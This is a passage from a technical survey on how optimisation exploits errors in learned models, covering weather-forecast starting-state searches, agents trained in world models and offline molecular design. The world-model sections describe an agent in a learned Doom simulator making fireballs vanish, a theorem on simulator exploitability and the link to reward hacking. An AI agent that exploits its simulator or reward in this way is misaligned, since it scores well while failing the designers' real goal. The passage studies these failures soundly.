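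There is also evidence that part of the correction was real. On average, the fitted states strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Other studies, including one that used weather balloons, suggest that ERA5 makes this circulation too weak. But adding the average correction to the ERA5 states reduced GraphCast's error by only 1% to 2% over 30 days. Almost all of the gain came from changes specific to each date, and the evidence about ERA5's average circulation doesn't show whether those changes were real.

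Vonich and Hakim repeated the procedure for twelve dates with a different reanalysis, MERRA-2, and GraphCast's gains were at least as large. The gains are therefore unlikely to depend on some peculiarity of ERA5. They could still come from compensating for GraphCast's errors, because the search still used GraphCast.

### Letting the search correct the model

In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026), Vonich and Hakim used 36 start dates in 2017 to try to separate the two kinds of correction.

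The first constraint was a penalty on small-scale noise. AI weather models smooth away fine detail in their first step, so noise in the starting state hardly affects the forecast error, and minimising that error does little to remove it. The penalty grows with the square of the difference between the change at each grid point and the changes at its four neighbours. It makes the fitted states smoother, but a smooth change can still compensate for a fault in GraphCast.

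They also let the search adjust GraphCast itself, using a method called low-rank adaptation. A neural network stores much of what it has learned in large tables of numbers, or matrices. A matrix with 500 rows and 500 columns has 250,000 entries, and adjusting each one separately would give the search a great deal of freedom. Low-rank adaptation instead multiplies a column of 500 numbers by a row of 500 numbers and adds the result to the matrix, so the search adjusts only 1,000 numbers. It can also use a few such pairs.

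With the starting state fixed at ERA5's version, a correction of about 90,000 numbers, 0.25% of GraphCast's total, cut the day-ten error by 86%, about as much as changing only the starting state had. A correction of only 1,536 numbers cut it by 71%. In the small example, a search that could change only model A's growth factor would raise it from 1.6 to 2.5 and also forecast exactly 20 from the wrong start of 8.

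When the search could change both the starting state and the model, too many combinations produced a good forecast. In the example, any starting strength and growth factor that multiply to 20 fit perfectly, including the true pair of 10 and 2. Vonich and Hakim varied a penalty that shifted the correction between the starting state and the model. Across the full range of penalties, GraphCast's average error over ten days fell by between 74% and 80%, so its accuracy gave almost no indication of how the correction should be divided.

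Pangu-Weather's gain kept rising, but very slowly, as more of the correction went into the starting state. The researchers had expected it to peak at an intermediate split, where the model correction would absorb GraphCast's own faults. As the split moved from even to almost entirely in favour of the starting state, GraphCast's gain from the new starting state alone rose from 29% to 75%, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 8% to 13%. The noise penalty was applied throughout, so it was clearly not enough to close the gap.

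### Accepting only changes that help both models

The third remedy also uses Pangu-Weather in the search. In each round, the search uses GraphCast's gradient to compute a change to the starting state and a change to GraphCast itself. If the new starting state improves both models' forecasts, the search keeps it. If it improves only GraphCast's, the search discards it and changes GraphCast instead. Otherwise it changes nothing. The search scores each forecast by its error over ten days in the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals (hPa), a standard summary of large-scale weather about five and a half kilometres up.

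| Reduction in error over ten days | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast, new start only | 79% | 31% |
| Pangu-Weather, same start | 14% | 21% |
| GraphCast, new start and model correction | not applicable | 75% |

The rule narrowed the gap between the models from 64 percentage points to 10, mostly because GraphCast's gain fell by 48 points. Pangu-Weather's gain rose by 7. GraphCast regained nearly all of those 48 points once the model correction was included, as we would expect if the rule moved compensation for GraphCast's errors out of the starting state and into the model.

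In the small example, the rule would let the starting strength rise from 8 to about 11.1, where model B forecasts exactly 20. Raising model A's growth factor from 1.6 to 1.8 would then bring its forecast to 20 as well. The new start is closer to the truth than either the archive's 8 or the unrestricted search's 12.5. It is still too high, because both models make disturbances grow too slowly and the rule cannot detect an error they share.

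The two models could well share errors, because both learned from ERA5. Vonich and Hakim also scored both against it, so a mistake in ERA5 could pass the test unnoticed. Using a second model can also block a good change. If model B's growth factor were 2.5, it would forecast 20 from the archive's wrong value of 8, and the rule would reject every move towards the truth.

Pangu-Weather's 21% isn't an independent result either, because the search accepted only changes that lowered Pangu-Weather's error on the same measure. A third model would give a fairer test. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that agreement between models can't prove a starting state is more accurate, and they call for tests with independent observations and more models.

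Stopping the search early is a simpler safeguard and may work about as well. In the search without the rule, Pangu-Weather's forecasts often improved at first, then got worse as the search continued to fit GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim compared the two searches at the points where Pangu-Weather's forecasts were best, the one without the rule did better on half of the dates. Stopping early still requires a second model to determine when to stop, but it doesn't require a decision about every change.

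The model correction does not improve GraphCast in general. When GraphCast started from the original ERA5 state, the correction improved the first day's forecast by 7% but made the fifth day's 9% worse. It works only with the starting state that the search fitted alongside it, so it may partly be overfitted to the accidents of one stretch of weather. In a last experiment, a separate correction for each forecast day cut GraphCast's error by 87%, compared with 79% for changing the starting state alone. Vonich and Hakim say they are less certain that their earlier 30-day result showed a longer limit to predictability, because this fit was so easy.

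### Searching for a worse heatwave

A search for extreme weather has no later observations to match, so it relies on the model alone to estimate how bad the weather could get. Extreme events are scarce in the training data, and *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2025) points to evidence that this limits how well models predict them. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025), Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck found that small changes to the inputs can make an AI model forecast extreme events that do not exist.

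Whittaker and Di Luca (2026), in *Constructing extreme heatwave storylines with differentiable climate models*, a study first released in 2025, looked for a worse version of the June 2021 heatwave. That event set a Canadian record of 49.6°C in the village of Lytton. They used NeuralGCM, a model that combines physical equations with a neural network, and started it on 21 June, eight days before the peak. The search minimised

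β·T_ref/T + Σ λᵢ·(Δxᵢ/sᵢ)²

T is the average temperature over the region during the last five days of the simulation, and T_ref is a fixed reference temperature, so the first term falls as the region gets hotter. In the second term, Δxᵢ is the change to a starting variable such as temperature or humidity, and sᵢ is that variable's typical size. The weights β and λᵢ determine how much extra heat justifies a larger change. The second term is a trust region in the form of a penalty, centred on the real atmosphere of 21 June.

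For comparison, Whittaker and Di Luca ran an ensemble of 75 ordinary simulations with small random variations. After 75 rounds, the search found a heatwave 3.7°C more intense than the worst of these. The region's temperature peaked at 38.9°C, compared with 37.0°C after a 50-round search.

In ERA5, the real peak was nearly 40°C. NeuralGCM's ordinary forecast from eight days ahead was about 6°C too cool at the peak, partly because its grid is coarse and partly because it omits how dry soil heats the air. The search therefore found a heatwave that was extreme for the model but peaked slightly below the real one. The optimised heatwave did last longer than the real one, because the objective rewarded heat on all five days.

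The number of rounds also affected the answer. The longer search halved β and every λᵢ, which leaves the best possible solution unchanged, so the extra 1.9°C seems to have come from searching for longer. The shorter search stopped too early, and the longer one may have too. Whittaker and Di Luca say the shorter search took a third less computation than the ensemble because it used 50 simulations instead of 75. That understates the computation it needed, since each round also involves calculating a gradient.

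The changes to the starting state reached 5°C in places, which was within the ensemble's range. Wind, humidity and surface pressure also stayed within the ensemble's range during the heatwave. In the public review of the draft of *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025), one referee asked what had caused the heat if none of these factors was extreme, and suggested that their combination might be. Checking each variable separately would also miss an impossible combination, as it did in the search for the best wine.

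### Physical equations inside the model

NeuralGCM's physical core is the main protection against an impossible combination. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) describes how this core solves the primitive equations, which apply the laws of motion and the conservation of mass and energy to air on a rotating globe. A neural network adds the effects of processes that the core does not represent, such as cloud formation.

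The search can choose only the starting state, after which the equations require wind, pressure and temperature to change together. To keep the region hot more than a week later, the search had to produce a heat-trapping weather pattern, and it did so by strengthening the ridge of high pressure that had caused the real heatwave. Purely learned models have no such equations, and *Forecast error diagnostics in neural weather models* (2025) notes that they can predict unrealistic physical balances.

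This constraint has a firmer basis than the pricing rules in earlier sections, because the laws of motion hold even for weather that nobody has recorded. However, the neural network could still respond wrongly to unfamiliar weather, and the equations do not require the starting state to be one the real atmosphere could reach. Whittaker and Di Luca suggest making the changes obey conservation laws, but did not try this.

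The equations also don't correct a badly chosen objective. The search maximised temperature at the 1,000 hPa pressure level, which is often below ground in the Canadian Rockies, so part of the target was the temperature of air that doesn't exist. Whittaker and Di Luca checked the temperature higher up, at 850 hPa, and found consistent results.

Comparing models' gradients gives some idea of how much the physics helps. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes work by Tian and colleagues, who compared GraphCast and NeuralGCM with a conventional physics-based model. GraphCast's gradients overstated the effect of moisture about tenfold and did not show the expected influence of conditions upstream. NeuralGCM's gradients were instead noisy from one vertical level to the next. An earlier study of the storm Xynthia, which Whittaker and Di Luca cite, was more favourable to purely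 learned models. It found that one such model's gradients over 36 hours closely resembled those of a physics-based model.

When Whittaker and Di Luca repeated the heatwave search on a finer version of NeuralGCM, it again produced a more extreme heatwave than the ensemble did. They recommend running the optimised starting states in a conventional weather model to check whether the extra heat depends on NeuralGCM's errors, but they have not done this.

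### How the penalty sets the extreme

Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, used NeuralGCM to turn Hurricane Fiona, which moved north to Canada in 2022, into a storm like Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and struck the eastern United States in 2012. They searched for changes to the starting weather that would produce the lowest possible pressure 48 hours later near where Sandy came ashore, and they varied the penalty on those changes. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, and Sandy's minimum was 940 hPa.

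| Penalty on changes | Lowest pressure |
|---|---|
| None | 896 hPa |
| Standard | 919 hPa |
| Five times the standard | 940 hPa |
| Ten times the standard | 950 hPa |
| No change allowed | 976 hPa |

The worst case is therefore far stronger than Sandy, equal to it or weaker, depending on the penalty. Hakim and Agrawal acknowledge that the choice of penalty is arbitrary. To estimate the worst plausible storm from this search, a planner would first have to decide how large an error or variation in the starting weather is plausible.

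In one test of the standard result, two finer versions of NeuralGCM, started from the same weather, gave pressures of 927 and 929 hPa. Each version has a separately trained neural network, so this is some evidence that the search did not exploit a single network's faults, although all the versions share the same design and learned from ERA5. None of them can represent the core of a hurricane properly. At the coarse resolution used for the search, the ordinary forecast gave Fiona a pressure of 976 to 990 hPa, when the real storm was at about 930 to 935 hPa.

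Weather balloon records provide a check that doesn't depend on any model. The optimised storm needed a mass of cold air to its west, where the temperature fell to −22°C at the 500 hPa level. The lowest temperature measured at that level over Wallops Island, Virginia, for that date and hour is −21°C, in records since 1963. The cold air was therefore at about the limit of what has been observed at that time of year. Hakim and Agrawal also tried 1,000 random changes of similar size to the starting weather, and none produced a storm remotely like the optimised one. The storm may be possible, but the search doesn't show how likely it is.

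A penalty on changes also confines the search to extremes that are close to one real starting state. Lin, Chien and colleagues (2026) raise this limitation in *Extremes on Rewind* and work backwards instead. They give an AI model the final state of a known extreme and have it generate 1,000 possible versions of the preceding 66 hours. The histories were nearly as varied as ordinary forecasts, but not all were physically realistic. For the 2021 heatwave, every history began warmer than the real weather and stayed warm, so none reproduced the rapid heating that made the event so unusual.

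## Agents trained inside a learned simulator

A search over a weather model picks one starting state and lets the forecast run. Other simulators take an action at every step, so a program can practise in them, and each step gives it another chance to exploit an error in the simulator. Researchers call such a simulator a world model, which *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines as a predictive model of how an environment changes and how those changes depend on an agent's actions. The agent is the program that acts, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest total reward, a score the designer defines.

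Iyer's sales network was a world model in this sense, but Iyer mostly tested it on plans fixed in advance, whereas here the search generates the plan. Engineers accept the risk because practice in the real world is slow and expensive, and a robot can break if it falls.

### The Doom experiment

The best-known demonstration is in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). The paper uses a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs across a room and the player dodges left or right. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average of more than 750 counts as solving the task.

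*World Models* used recordings of 10,000 games by a player who moved at random. One network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers. A second learned to predict, from those numbers and the player's move, the next 64 numbers and whether the player dies. With each prediction fed back in as input, the second network could run as a game on its own. The agent was a simple formula with 1,088 adjustable weights. An evolutionary search, run entirely in the simulated game, tried many sets of weights and built new sets from those that kept the agent alive longest.

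In early runs, the agent learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. If a fireball began to form anyway, the agent moved in a way that made the fireball vanish. Neither trick works in real Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the agent received the simulator's internal state as an input, which is like letting a player read the game's memory. The recordings also contained little play from long games, since a random player survives only about 210 steps on average.

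They then varied a setting called the temperature, which controls how random the simulator is, and tested each resulting agent in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random player | – | 210 |

The simulator assigns probabilities to several possible next moments and draws one. A temperature setting changes these probabilities, usually by raising each to the power 1/temperature and rescaling them to add up to one. Suppose the network gives a monster a 5% chance of firing in the next step. At a temperature of 1 the chance stays at 5%, at 0.5 it drops to 0.3%, and at 0.1 it is less than one in a trillion. At 1.15 it rises to about 7%.

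At that temperature the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so it needed no trick to score 2,086 and had no reason to learn to dodge. In the real game it scored slightly below the random player, but the gap was small enough that it could be due to chance.

The vanishing fireballs were a separate fault, because they depended on the agent's movements. Randomness helps against this fault because the movements that put out a fireball in one run fail when the simulator responds differently in the next. Ha and Schmidhuber's *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the work, reports that the search scored each set of weights by its average over 16 runs. A trick that works only occasionally has a lower average than dodging, which also works in the real game.

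Too much randomness makes the simulated game too hard to learn from. Fireballs wander, and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason, so good and bad movements earn similar scores. The agent trained at 1.30 played more safely but averaged only 753 in the real game. The standard deviation of its scores was 139, compared with 556 for the agent trained at 1.15.

The simulated score falls with every increase in temperature, so a designer who relied on it would pick 0.10, the setting in the table that does worst in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best only because they could test in the real game.

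### How small errors grow

Each simulated step starts from the previous prediction, so errors carry over. Suppose a model adds an error of 0.01 to the agent's position at every step, and the system multiplies any existing error by g. After n steps the total error is 0.01(gⁿ − 1)/(g − 1), or 0.01n when g is 1.

| Steps | g = 0.9 | g = 1 | g = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
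| 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1,378 |

The first column describes a system like a pendulum that friction brings to rest, and the last describes one like a pole balanced on its end. After five steps the three systems are hard to tell apart, but after 100 the forecast for the balanced pole is worthless. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) derive a limit on how much reward can be lost to such errors. The limit is tighter when small changes in the situation have little effect on the model, the reward and the policy.

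The table's figures are optimistic for a trained agent. Once the simulated state drifts from the recorded data, the error added at each step also tends to grow. Training then favours actions whose errors raise the predicted reward.

### Short runs and penalties for disagreement

The simplest remedy is to keep simulated runs short. In *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), Janner, Fu and colleagues start each simulated run from a situation the agent really encountered and follow the model for only a few steps. Their method needed less real experience than earlier model-based methods and matched the final performance of the best methods that use no model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches this approach, and says that training often uses 5 to 20 times as many simulated steps as real ones, with the real steps limiting the effect of the model's bias.

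A second remedy is to train several models on the same data and distrust them where their predictions differ. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes two versions. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward in proportion to the disagreement, and MOReL ends the run when disagreement passes a threshold. Both create a trust region bounded by the models' disagreement rather than by distance from the data.

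Penalising disagreement between models works only if they disagree where they are wrong. Ten decision trees fitted to the shop's records from the first section would all predict sales of 80 units at a price of 20, so the penalty would be zero at a price where the shop needs it.

A penalty can also rule out the best option. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two slot machines. The records cover only the first, which pays out half the time. The models' predictions differ about ten times as much for the second, so an agent with a large penalty never plays it, even if it pays out every time. Ni and colleagues instead train the agent across all the models without a penalty. It learns to try the second machine briefly and stay with whichever pays more. The risk is small when a wrong try loses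 one coin, but trying the unknown option would be harder to justify if it were a drug.

Removing the penalty also weakens the case for short runs. When a run stops after five steps, the agent has to estimate all later reward, and that estimate can be far too high for actions outside the data. If each step counts for 1% less than the one before, the estimate has a weight of 95% after five steps, 53% after 64 and less than 1% after 512. Ni and colleagues therefore use runs of 64 to 512 steps and cut them off where the models disagree too much. On 33 standard data sets, their method was about as good as the leading cautious methods, and it beat all earlier results on seven. Versions with short runs failed because they overestimated future reward.

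By 2026, short runs were still standard but no longer looked essential, and researchers were also using disagreement to decide where a run should end. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) had already adapted run length to the model's certainty. Another option is to plan a short way ahead and replan after every real step. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small gaps between predicted and actual reward with this approach, though it examined just one task, over 30 test episodes.

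Exploiting the model's errors does less harm when the agent keeps returning to the real world. *Physical AI* (2026), an October survey, describes robots that learn from the errors their latest policy makes in the real world. It still lists the model's accuracy and the coverage of its data as limits on training in simulation.

### Reversed preferences

It might seem that a sufficiently accurate simulator would be safe. In May 2026, Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), proved that accuracy short of perfection is almost never enough to rule out exploitation as they define it. Their definition concerns how a simulator ranks policies. Let J(A) be the total reward that policy A earns on average in reality, and Ĵ(A) the total it earns in the simulator. The simulator is exploitable if the available policies include some A and B for which

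J(A) > J(B) but Ĵ(B) > Ĵ(A)

In Doom, policy A might dodge fireballs and policy B might put them out. A simulator that overstated every policy's reward by half would be very inaccurate but not exploitable, because it would still rank the policies correctly.

The theorem applies to any set that contains a policy and all small variations of it. On such a set, every simulator is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as reality does, or all of them earn the same reward, either in the simulator or in reality.

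A policy with two adjustable probabilities, p and q, shows why. Suppose that a small increase in p adds real reward at a rate of 1 and simulated reward at a rate of 3, while for q the real rate is 3 and the simulated rate is 1. Raising either probability increases both rewards. But if the agent raises p by 0.01 and lowers q by 0.01, simulated reward rises by 0.02 and real reward falls by 0.02, so the old and new policies are a reversed pair. A change like this exists wherever the real and simulated rates are not proportional. If they are proportional, with the same sign, throughout even a small region, the proof shows that the ranking of all policies must be the same in the simulator as in reality.

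Considering only policies close to the best does not avoid the problem, because that set also contains small variations. But if every policy in the set really performs within some margin of the best, picking the worse of two because their ranking is reversed lowers performance by no more than that margin.

The theorem guarantees that a reversed pair exists, but not that training will find it or that it matters. In the example, an ordinary training step would raise p and q in proportion to the simulator's rates, say by 0.03 and 0.01. Real reward would then rise by 0.06, even though the simulator is exploitable. The reversal may also be tiny. If the real rates are 1 and 1 and the simulator's are 1.01 and 1, raising p by 0.1 and lowering q by 0.1005 gains 0.0005 in the simulator and loses 0.0005 in reality. According to the paper, small, rare reversals are unlikely to threaten safety. Its proofs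 cover only environments with finitely many states and actions. The Doom scores are better evidence that exploitation can be severe in practice.

### A safe planning horizon

To set aside trivial reversals, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also defines a version in which each side must prefer its policy by more than a tolerance ε. It then calculates how far ahead an agent can plan without any risk of a reversal that large. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1. Let δ be the simulator's largest error in the probabilities of what happens next, on a scale from 0 to 1, over every state and action. The safe horizon is

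H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

The horizon is an effective number of steps. An agent that values each step's reward at 90% of the previous one's has a horizon of 10.

With a tolerance of 1 and a largest error of 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing the error a hundredfold, to 0.0001, extends it only to 101. The formula can't be improved in general, because some pairs of models reach the limit exactly, but most simulators will do better than this worst case.

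It is hard to use because δ is the largest error in any situation, including those nobody has recorded. A simulator could predict 99.9% of held-out steps correctly and still be completely wrong about one unrecorded action. Its δ would then be 1, and the safe horizon with a tolerance of 1 would be two steps.

### The link to reward hacking

Reward hacking is a related failure in which the reward, rather than the simulator, is wrong. The agent scores well on the stated reward but does badly at what the designer wanted. Joar Skalse and colleagues defined it in 2022 by the same kind of reversal, except that two reward functions, instead of two models of the environment, rank a pair of policies in opposite orders.

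*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives both failures from one theorem and shows how to turn any case of model exploitation into reward hacking. If policy A scores higher than policy B in the real environment but lower in the simulator, we can keep the real environment and define a new reward that favours whatever B does more often than A. B then scores higher than A under the new reward, although A still scores higher under the original.

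Not every case of reward hacking can be recast as model exploitation. For example, a designer might want an agent to press the left button but mistakenly reward it for pressing the right button. An agent that learns to press the right button is hacking the reward, but no forecasting error could produce this mismatch, because the reward doesn't depend on what happens after each press. A perfect simulator would therefore eliminate model exploitation but not reward hacking.

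Imperfect rewards and simulators also differ when an agent must choose from a short list of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that, apart from a degenerate case, such a list always allows some imperfect reward that cannot be hacked. The new paper shows that simulators have no such general guarantee. Its counterexample is harmless, however, because it uses three policies that every possible simulator ranks in the same order.

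### Repairing a simulator by asking which step looks real

Penalties and short runs keep the agent away from the simulator's errors. *RENEW*, released in July 2026, tries to correct those errors without recording any new experience. A judge sees two simulated steps and says which is more realistic. The question must be about realism, because a judge asked which step is better for the task might prefer one where the agent reaches its goal by passing through a wall.

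The method treats the simulator's probabilities as a prediction of the judge's answer. Suppose the simulator gives a 60% chance that an agent walking into a wall passes through it and a 20% chance that it stops. The predicted chance that the judge prefers stopping is 20/(20 + 60), or 25%. If the judge prefers stopping, training raises the predicted chance of that answer by shifting the simulator's probability from passing through to stopping. The judge mostly compares outcomes in situations where several copies of the simulator disagree, which saves effort.

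Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested this on simulators of small mazes, using 1,600 judgements each. In 10-by-10 mazes, questions aimed at disagreement raised the share of steps predicted correctly from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% for evenly spread questions. In 20-by-20 mazes the advantage was smaller, at 94.9% against 93.2%. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, questions aimed at disagreement improved the simulator, while evenly spread questions made it worse.

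The judge in these tests was a program that knew the true rules, so the results don't show how well people would do. People easily notice an object passing through a wall, but might not notice a car that brakes slightly too well. Each judgement also carries little information. When a simulator was trained from scratch, it took about a million judgements to match the results of training on 1,000 recorded steps, so the method makes sense mainly where new recordings are dangerous or impossible. The study measured the simulators' accuracy, not whether agents trained in them did better afterwards, and an agent could still exploit the steps that the simulators predicted wrongly.

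### Building in the laws of motion

Structural constraints can prevent some errors. *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ramesh and Ravindran, 2022) compared two learned simulators of jointed machines, such as pendulums and carts balancing poles. In the first, an ordinary network predicted the next position and speed directly. The second used networks only to learn the machine's potential energy and how its mass is distributed, then calculated the acceleration from the equations of mechanics. This structure ties changes in the machine's energy to the work its motors do, and the second simulator's energy errors were much smaller.

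Both agents practised in simulated runs of 16 steps. The growth rate in the table is positive when small differences between two runs tend to grow.

| Machine | Growth rate | 16-step error, ordinary | 16-step error, physics | Reward, ordinary | Reward, physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −0.08 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 787 | 787 |
| Cart with two poles | 0.32 | 2.62 | 0.97 | 786 | 828 |
| Two-link arm (Acrobot) | 0.43 | 4.90 | 2.21 | 765 | 912 |
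| Cart with three poles | 0.81 | 18.25 | 1.36 | 757 | 917 |

Building physics into the pendulum simulator made it six times more accurate but did not improve the agent, because the ordinary network was already good enough. With three poles, where errors grow quickly, only the agent trained in the physics simulator succeeded at the task. On the three harder machines, the physics version also needed only a quarter as much real experience.

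The test suited the constraint because Ramesh and Ravindran wrote the environments from the same equations, without friction or contact between objects. Those assumptions are false for a walking robot. In *Learning to Walk from Three Minutes of Real-World Data*, Levy, Westenbroek and Fridovich-Keil (2024) kept the equations for the robot's body, whose masses and dimensions they knew, and trained networks to estimate only the remaining forces, such as those from the ground. With simulated runs of up to 20 steps, a real four-legged robot learned to walk from three minutes of real experience. It reached 0.98 metres per second on hard ground and 0.53 on memory foam.

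*PH-Dreamer* (Luan and Shi, 2026) uses a softer constraint, a training penalty that encourages part of a simulator's internal state to follow rules for the flow and loss of energy. This penalty and a second one, which favours smooth, low-energy movements, together raised the average reward on six simulated tasks from 763 to 789, a gain Luan and Shi call modest. These figures use the best of several training runs for each method, so the optimiser's curse may account for part of the difference.

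## Designing materials and molecules with a predictive model

A chemist looking for a better superconductor, like an engineer training a robot, may use a learned model because real trials are slow and expensive. Making and testing one compound can take days, and a fitted model can score millions of candidates in that time. Researchers call such a model a surrogate because it replaces a costly experiment or simulation. In offline design, they fit the surrogate to past experiments and use it to search for a candidate better than any on record, without running new experiments during the search.

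Kim and colleagues distinguish methods that search a surrogate from generative methods, which learn what real designs look like and produce new ones with a requested property. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a design x given a desired value y is proportional to p(x)·p(y|x). The p(x) term is low for designs unlike any on record, so it works as a learned trust region. But p(y|x) still comes from a fitted model, so requesting a value far above any on record can produce designs whose predicted values are high only because of that model's errors.

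### Following the gradient to an impossible alloy

Suppose a laboratory describes each alloy by its percentages of two metals, a and b, which always add up to 100. The alloy's true strength is 20 + 0.5a. An analyst fits a surrogate to the records and gets

predicted strength = 20 + 0.5a + c·(a + b − 100)

The last term is zero for every alloy on record, so the data don't determine c. Suppose fitting happens to give c = 0.2. The prediction then rises by 0.7 for each extra point of a and by 0.2 for each extra point of b, so gradient ascent raises both. Starting from a = 60% and b = 40%, a hundred steps of size 1 lead to a = 130% and b = 60%, with a predicted strength of 103, compared with 70 for the strongest real alloy.

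Every other value of c except −0.25 also leads the search away from real alloys, and nothing in the fitting favours −0.25. A chemist can repair this surrogate by requiring the percentages to add up to 100. But when dozens of numbers describe a molecule, very few combinations correspond to anything real, and writing out every rule is as impractical as it was for the wine measurements. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, describe valid designs as a thin sheet in a high-dimensional space. The surrogate has learned from designs on the sheet, and if its predictions wrongly rise away from the sheet, the search leaves it.

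### Conservative objective models

Trabucco and colleagues proposed finding these false slopes during training and lowering them. Each round of training starts from recorded designs, runs 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current surrogate, and notes where the search ends. It then adjusts the surrogate to reduce

½·(mean squared error on the records) + α·(average prediction where the search ends − average prediction at the records)

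Suppose a recorded compound measured 10, and the search from it ends at an untested variant that the surrogate rates at 15. With α = 1, training lowers the variant's prediction and raises the recorded compound's. The recorded compound's prediction stops rising at 11, because beyond that point the squared-error penalty would grow faster than the reward for a higher prediction. The variant has no measurement, so no error penalty limits the fall in its prediction, which continues until the search no longer ends there. In a real neural network the two predictions are linked, and lowering one also changes the predictions for similar compounds.

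The shop's penalty in the first section applied to every price above 12, whereas this one applies only to designs the search reaches. It still rests on the assumption that a prediction well above the recorded values is probably wrong, so training lowers the variant's prediction even if the variant really is worth 15. With a large α, only the recorded designs have high predictions and the search can't move away from them, while a small α leaves the false slopes in place.

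Choosing α properly would require new experiments, which offline design rules out. Trabucco and colleagues instead limited how far the average prediction for the designs at the end of the search could exceed the average for the recorded designs, and adjusted α during training to meet that limit. They used one limit for all continuous problems and another for all discrete ones. The final search starts from the best recorded design and takes 50 steps, as in training, so it stays where training has corrected the surrogate. In 2021 the method was the best on four of seven test problems, which included proteins and superconductors, and it beat the best earlier method by a factor of 1.16 overall.

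Later work has questioned how much protection conservative training gives. Ma and Zhao tested a simpler version, boosted trees trained to predict a low estimate rather than an average one. On one task, two training runs with identical settings produced one model that worked as intended and another that overestimated the winning candidate by more than the allowed tolerance in 30% of searches over 100 candidates.

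### Training for the right order

A surrogate, like an agent's simulator, can get every value wrong and still lead to the best choice if it ranks the candidates correctly. *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (2024) therefore trained surrogates to order pairs of designs correctly rather than to predict their values.

Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, developed this further. For a pair in which design A measured better than design B, their training loss is

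max(0, 0.4 − (score of A − score of B))

If the surrogate scores A at 1.0 and B at 0.9, the loss is 0.3, and it reaches zero once A's score is 0.4 higher than B's. Most training pairs match one of the best recorded designs with one of the others, so training puts little weight on ordering bad designs among themselves.

They tested it on Design-Bench, a standard set of problems in which the method is given only the poorer designs. A score of 0 matches the worst design in the full data set, and a score of 1 matches the best.

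| Problem | Best design the method could see | Ranking (2024) | Ranking focused on the best designs | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductors | 0.400 | 0.514 | 0.506 | 0.504 |
| DNA, 8 letters | 0.439 | 0.982 | 0.988 | 0.977 |
| DNA, 10 letters | 0.467 | 0.675 | 0.686 | 0.655 |
| Ant-like robot | 0.565 | 0.940 | 0.941 | 0.958 |
| Four-legged robot | 0.884 | 0.951 | 0.959 | 0.967 |

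The main comparison covers methods published since 2024, so it leaves out the original conservative models. All the methods in the last three columns improve on the records, but the differences between them are mostly smaller than the variation between repeated runs. On superconductors, even the best method went only about a fifth of the way from the best design available to it to the best one known. The scores are also generous because they count only the best of the 128 designs each method proposes, and a laboratory would have to make all 128 to find it.

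Lyu and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, training a surrogate to rank designs gives a tighter upper limit on error than training it to predict their values. A tighter limit doesn't guarantee a smaller error, and the limit for training on values can be very loose. Suppose good designs beat the rest by at least 0.1 and the surrogate's mean squared error is 0.001 in both groups, a typical error of about 0.03. When each good design is paired with each of the rest, the limit allows up to 80% of the pairs to be misordered, although errors that small would rarely reverse a gap of 0.1.

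Their other result is that, for every offline method, the error limit grows with the distance between the best designs and the data. In a test on a mathematical function with three peaks, they trained surrogates on the worst 60% of the points. Surrogates trained to rank designs misordered fewer pairs than those trained the ordinary way at every distance, but their errors also increased further from the data.

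### Accuracy where the search goes

In *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask what a surrogate must get right for the search to succeed. Average accuracy isn't enough, even for simple problems. They cite a proof about a family of bowl-shaped functions with values between 0 and 1. A computer can easily find the lowest point of such a function if it knows the formula, and it can learn to predict the function's values accurately on average from a moderate number of samples. But no method can use those samples to guarantee finding a point whose value is much less than 0.5 above the minimum. This is because almost all the samples look alike whichever function produced them, and the few places where the functions differ determine where the lowest point is.

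Qian and colleagues prove that accuracy along the optimiser's own path is enough for several types of problem. One is choosing a set of items one at a time, where each item adds less value the more the set already contains. With perfect predictions, a search for ten items is guaranteed to achieve at least 65% of the best possible value. Because each choice builds on the ones before, small errors weaken this guarantee. It falls to 59% if every prediction along the path is within 1% of the truth, and to 42% if every prediction is within 5%.

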